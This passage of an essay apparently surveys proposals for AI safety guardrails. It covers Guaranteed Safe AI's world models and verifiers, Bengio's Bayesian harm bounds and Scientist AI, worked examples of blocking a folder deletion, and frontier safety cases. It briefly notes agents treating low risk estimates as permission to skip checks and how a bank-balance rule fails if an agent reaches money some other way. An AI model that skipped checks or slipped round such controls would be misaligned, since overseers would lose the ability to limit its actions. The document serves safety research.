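In some recorded runs, an agent treated a low risk estimate as permission to proceed without further checks. A predictor can therefore make an agent less careful, much as reliable automation made Uber's operators less attentive. These results are relevant to the second half of Wallach and Allen's condition, because an agent can have information about consequences and still not use it properly.

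### Guaranteed Safe AI

A language model that checks another language model can make the same mistakes, and nobody can say in advance how often. Dalrymple and others proposed a stricter arrangement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would require a quantitative guarantee of safety, which could be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. It has three components:

- A *world model* should cover every future effect of the system's actions that is relevant to safety and, where feasible, overestimate the danger.
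- A *safety specification* states the property that the system must have.
- A *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification, provided the world model is right.

For example, an agent might pay a company's bills. The company needs at least £30,000 in its account for wages, so the specification requires that the balance never fall below that amount. In the world model, each payment lowers the balance by the amount paid plus a bank fee. Nobody knows the exact fee, but it is never more than £200, so the model uses £200.

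Let $b$ be the balance and $a$ the proposed payment. A simple check allows the payment only if

$$b - a - 200 \ge 30{,}000.$$

If the balance is £40,000, the agent can pay a bill of £9,800 but not one of £9,900. The verifier has to show that the balance stays above the limit after any sequence of payments. This is true because every permitted payment leaves at least £30,000, and in this model only payments change the balance. The proof depends only on the check, so it holds however complicated the agent is.

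The aviation monitors divide the work in the same way. The engineers represent the consequences in the world model beforehand and derive a rule from it. The check applies this stored rule.

### A predictor with several theories

Engineers can write down exactly how a bank balance changes, but most situations an agent meets have no such exact description. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and others, considers a predictor that assigns probabilities to several theories about the world. As evidence arrives, the predictor uses Bayesian updating to raise the probability of the theories that explain the evidence well and lower the probability of the others.

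Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. One estimate is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. This average can be too low if the true theory currently has a low probability, so the paper also derives an upper limit on the probability of harm.

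Let $P(i)$ be the probability of theory $i$ at the start and $P(i \mid Z)$ its probability after evidence $Z$. Let $P(H \mid i, x)$ be the probability that action $x$ causes harm if theory $i$ is true, and let $i^*$ be the true theory. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(H \mid i^*, x) \le \max_i \frac{P(i \mid Z)\,P(H \mid i, x)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

at every moment and for every action.

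The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it doesn't fall that far, we can write the true probability of harm as

$$P(H \mid i^*, x) = \frac{P(i^* \mid Z)\,P(H \mid i^*, x)}{P(i^* \mid Z)}.$$

The denominator is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, and the numerator is at most the largest such product among all the theories, which gives the limit.

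### Working through a threshold

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder called "old backups" to free disk space, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. The predictor has two theories. If the folder holds spare copies, deleting it has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying something important. If it holds the only copies, the chance is 90 per cent.

The theories start out equally likely. After reading the file names, the predictor gives the first a probability of 97 per cent and the second 3 per cent. The average chance of harm is

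$$0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.9 \approx 2.8\%,$$

so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The agent then looks for the same files elsewhere and finds them all. This lowers the probability of the second theory to 0.05 per cent and the average chance of harm to about 0.14 per cent, so the guardrail lets the agent delete the folder.

The upper limit is much more cautious. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a starting probability of one half, it is 20 times the largest product. The paper also shows that a predictor with a suitable cut-off can discard implausible theories and still probably keep the true one. The guardrail could then use the highest estimate among the theories that remain. The table assumes a cut-off of 1 per cent.

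| Estimate of harm | After reading the file names | After finding the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.8%, block | 0.14%, allow |
| Upper limit | 54%, block | 2.0%, block |
| Worst remaining theory | 90%, block | 0.1%, allow |

Even if the predictor became certain that the copies were spare, the upper limit would still be 20 × 0.1 per cent = 2 per cent, which would block the deletion. The problem gets worse with more theories. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, the multiplier would be ten million, and the guardrail would block almost everything. The limit also fails if none of the theories is true.

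A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk either. If an agent took 100 actions and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A designer could deal with this by giving the agent a budget for total risk and subtracting each action's estimate from it.

### Scientist AI

The predictor also has to be honest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a predictor called *Scientist AI*, which would have no goals of its own and would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. The paper suggests using it as a guardrail on agents that other developers build.

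In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose using a separate process to label each piece of text before training the predictor. An ordinary statement, such as "the bridge is safe", becomes a record that a particular person claimed the bridge was safe. The predictor then has to explain why people say things instead of learning to talk like them, and it treats whether the bridge is safe as a separate question. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, which gives it no incentive to learn to manipulate people.

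The guardrail compares acting with abstaining. Let $p_a$ be the predicted probability of harm if the agent acts and $p_0$ the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action if

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold. If $\alpha = \ln 10$, an action may multiply the odds of harm by up to ten.

Keeping the backups might also be risky, because a full disk could crash the computer. If the chance of losing data that way is 0.2 per cent, deleting the folder before the agent has found the copies multiplies the odds of losing data by about 14, and the guardrail blocks it. Once the agent has found the copies, deleting the folder is less risky than keeping it.

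Comparing odds has a drawback, however. The same threshold would block an action that raised the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in ten million, but allow one that raised it from 1 to 5 per cent. The second action adds far more risk, so designers would need different thresholds for different harms.

Like the interventionist account of harm, the test compares averages, so it couldn't distinguish between treatments A and B, which had the same recovery rate.

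Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A serious harm would get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way over many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this and that nothing in the training favours those few. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, such as using accurate harm estimates to pick the most damaging action, as the reversed ethical robot did.

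### Incomplete models

A common objection to all these proposals is that no model of the world is complete. The proof for the bill-paying agent assumes that only the agent's payments change the balance. If the company has a direct debit that nobody put in the model, the balance can fall below £30,000 even though the agent never breaks the rule.

Dalrymple and others reply that the model can be incomplete, as long as it has enough detail for the specification and the setting in which people use the system. That is a good answer for a bank account, because an accountant can list everything that takes money out of it, but it is much weaker for a specification such as "nobody gets hurt", which could involve almost anything.

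A model can also predict accurately and still lead to unsafe decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that errors can enter through what the system observes, what it remembers or how it carries out a decision. For example, the bill-paying agent could have a perfect model but read a balance that is a day old.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a system learns from experience and engineers can still analyse formally. Researchers can already measure the error of some learned world models. Engineers could add a safety margin for this error, just as they increase the separation distance around a robot arm to allow for sensor errors. But the error may be much larger in new conditions than in the familiar ones where researchers measured it.

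### Harms that nobody specified

A guardrail estimates the chance of particular harms, so someone has to specify them. If the specification covers only lost files, the guardrail will let an agent email the files to a stranger. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred's mistakes often came from unclear rules. SafePred sometimes failed to distinguish a real danger on the screen from harmless text, and they think even accurate predictions can't make up for an ambiguous rule.

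Designers could ask Bengio and colleagues' predictor questions in ordinary language, such as whether an action will "cause anyone to lose data they need", without listing every way this could happen. But the broader the question, the more the answer depends on how the predictor interprets it. If a designer asked whether an action would harm anyone's interests, the answer for most business decisions would be yes, since a company that wins a contract takes it from a competitor.

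Blocking an action can also cause harm. Auto GCAS has a tested manoeuvre to fall back on, but a software agent that stops halfway through a job may leave a system in a dangerous state. For instance, a guardrail might let the agent switch off an old security system and then block it from installing the new one. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to judge the whole plan before the agent started, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that predictors are worst at looking that far ahead.

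### Rare accidents

A predictor has few examples of rare accidents to learn from. If an action has never caused an accident in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the risk of an accident is below one in a million would take three million trials without one. The world-model theorems do not help, because the errors they permit can be larger than the probability of a rare accident.

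A predictor can estimate risk better by modelling the causes of accidents than by only counting them. For example, it can work out that deleting the only copy of a database destroys the data without records of many such deletions. The Bayesian approach allows for such reasoning, and relying on the remaining theory that predicts the most harm protects against a danger that seems unlikely but possible. This works only if at least one of the predictor's theories includes the danger. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to what the predictor could reasonably infer from its data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the predictor couldn't have inferred.

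Bengio also said that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That seems right for an agent that can invent plans its monitor doesn't understand. Narrower checks are easier, and the rule about the bank balance works however clever the agent is, as long as the agent can't change the rule or reach the money some other way.

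### The state of the proposals in 2026

Predictive guardrails such as SafePred exist as research prototypes, and *SeerGuard* (2026) proposes a similar one for agents that operate phones. Scientist AI is less advanced. Bengio and colleagues' proof covers only the predictor, and they list requirements for the process that labels the training text but do not provide a finished method. As a result, nobody can yet compare Scientist AI's false alarms or missed dangers with SafePred's.

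Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, is trying to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the proof as a formal safety case. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero's work. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, computing and an office in Berlin, and says it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's most advanced models (LawZero, 2026).

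Guaranteed Safe AI for general-purpose agents is also still a plan. *Foundation World Models* presents its learned, verifiable models as a vision for the next generation of agents, and supports this vision with early results on separate parts of the problem.

### Safety cases for the most advanced models

Developers have to decide what to train and release before these programmes finish. One proposal is to require a safety case like those in other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes training, so they would need this explanation before the finished model exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case for such models much as engineers do elsewhere, so it applies to a system in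 a given context.

A software agent's context is hard to specify. A safety case for a robot arm can name the tool, the load and the people nearby, but an agent's developer may not know which programs it will use or what users will ask it to do. The developer could restrict the agent to certain tools and permissions and base the safety case on those limits. If the safety case relies on a predictive guardrail, it should include tests like Zhao and colleagues', in which irrelevant text replaces the predictions. Otherwise, a good safety score might only mean that the guardrail kept the agent from doing much.

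A safety case for training also has to cover what an agent could do during training and testing. The agents in AISI's test acted on the live internet while researchers were still evaluating them, so a guardrail added only at release would have come too late.
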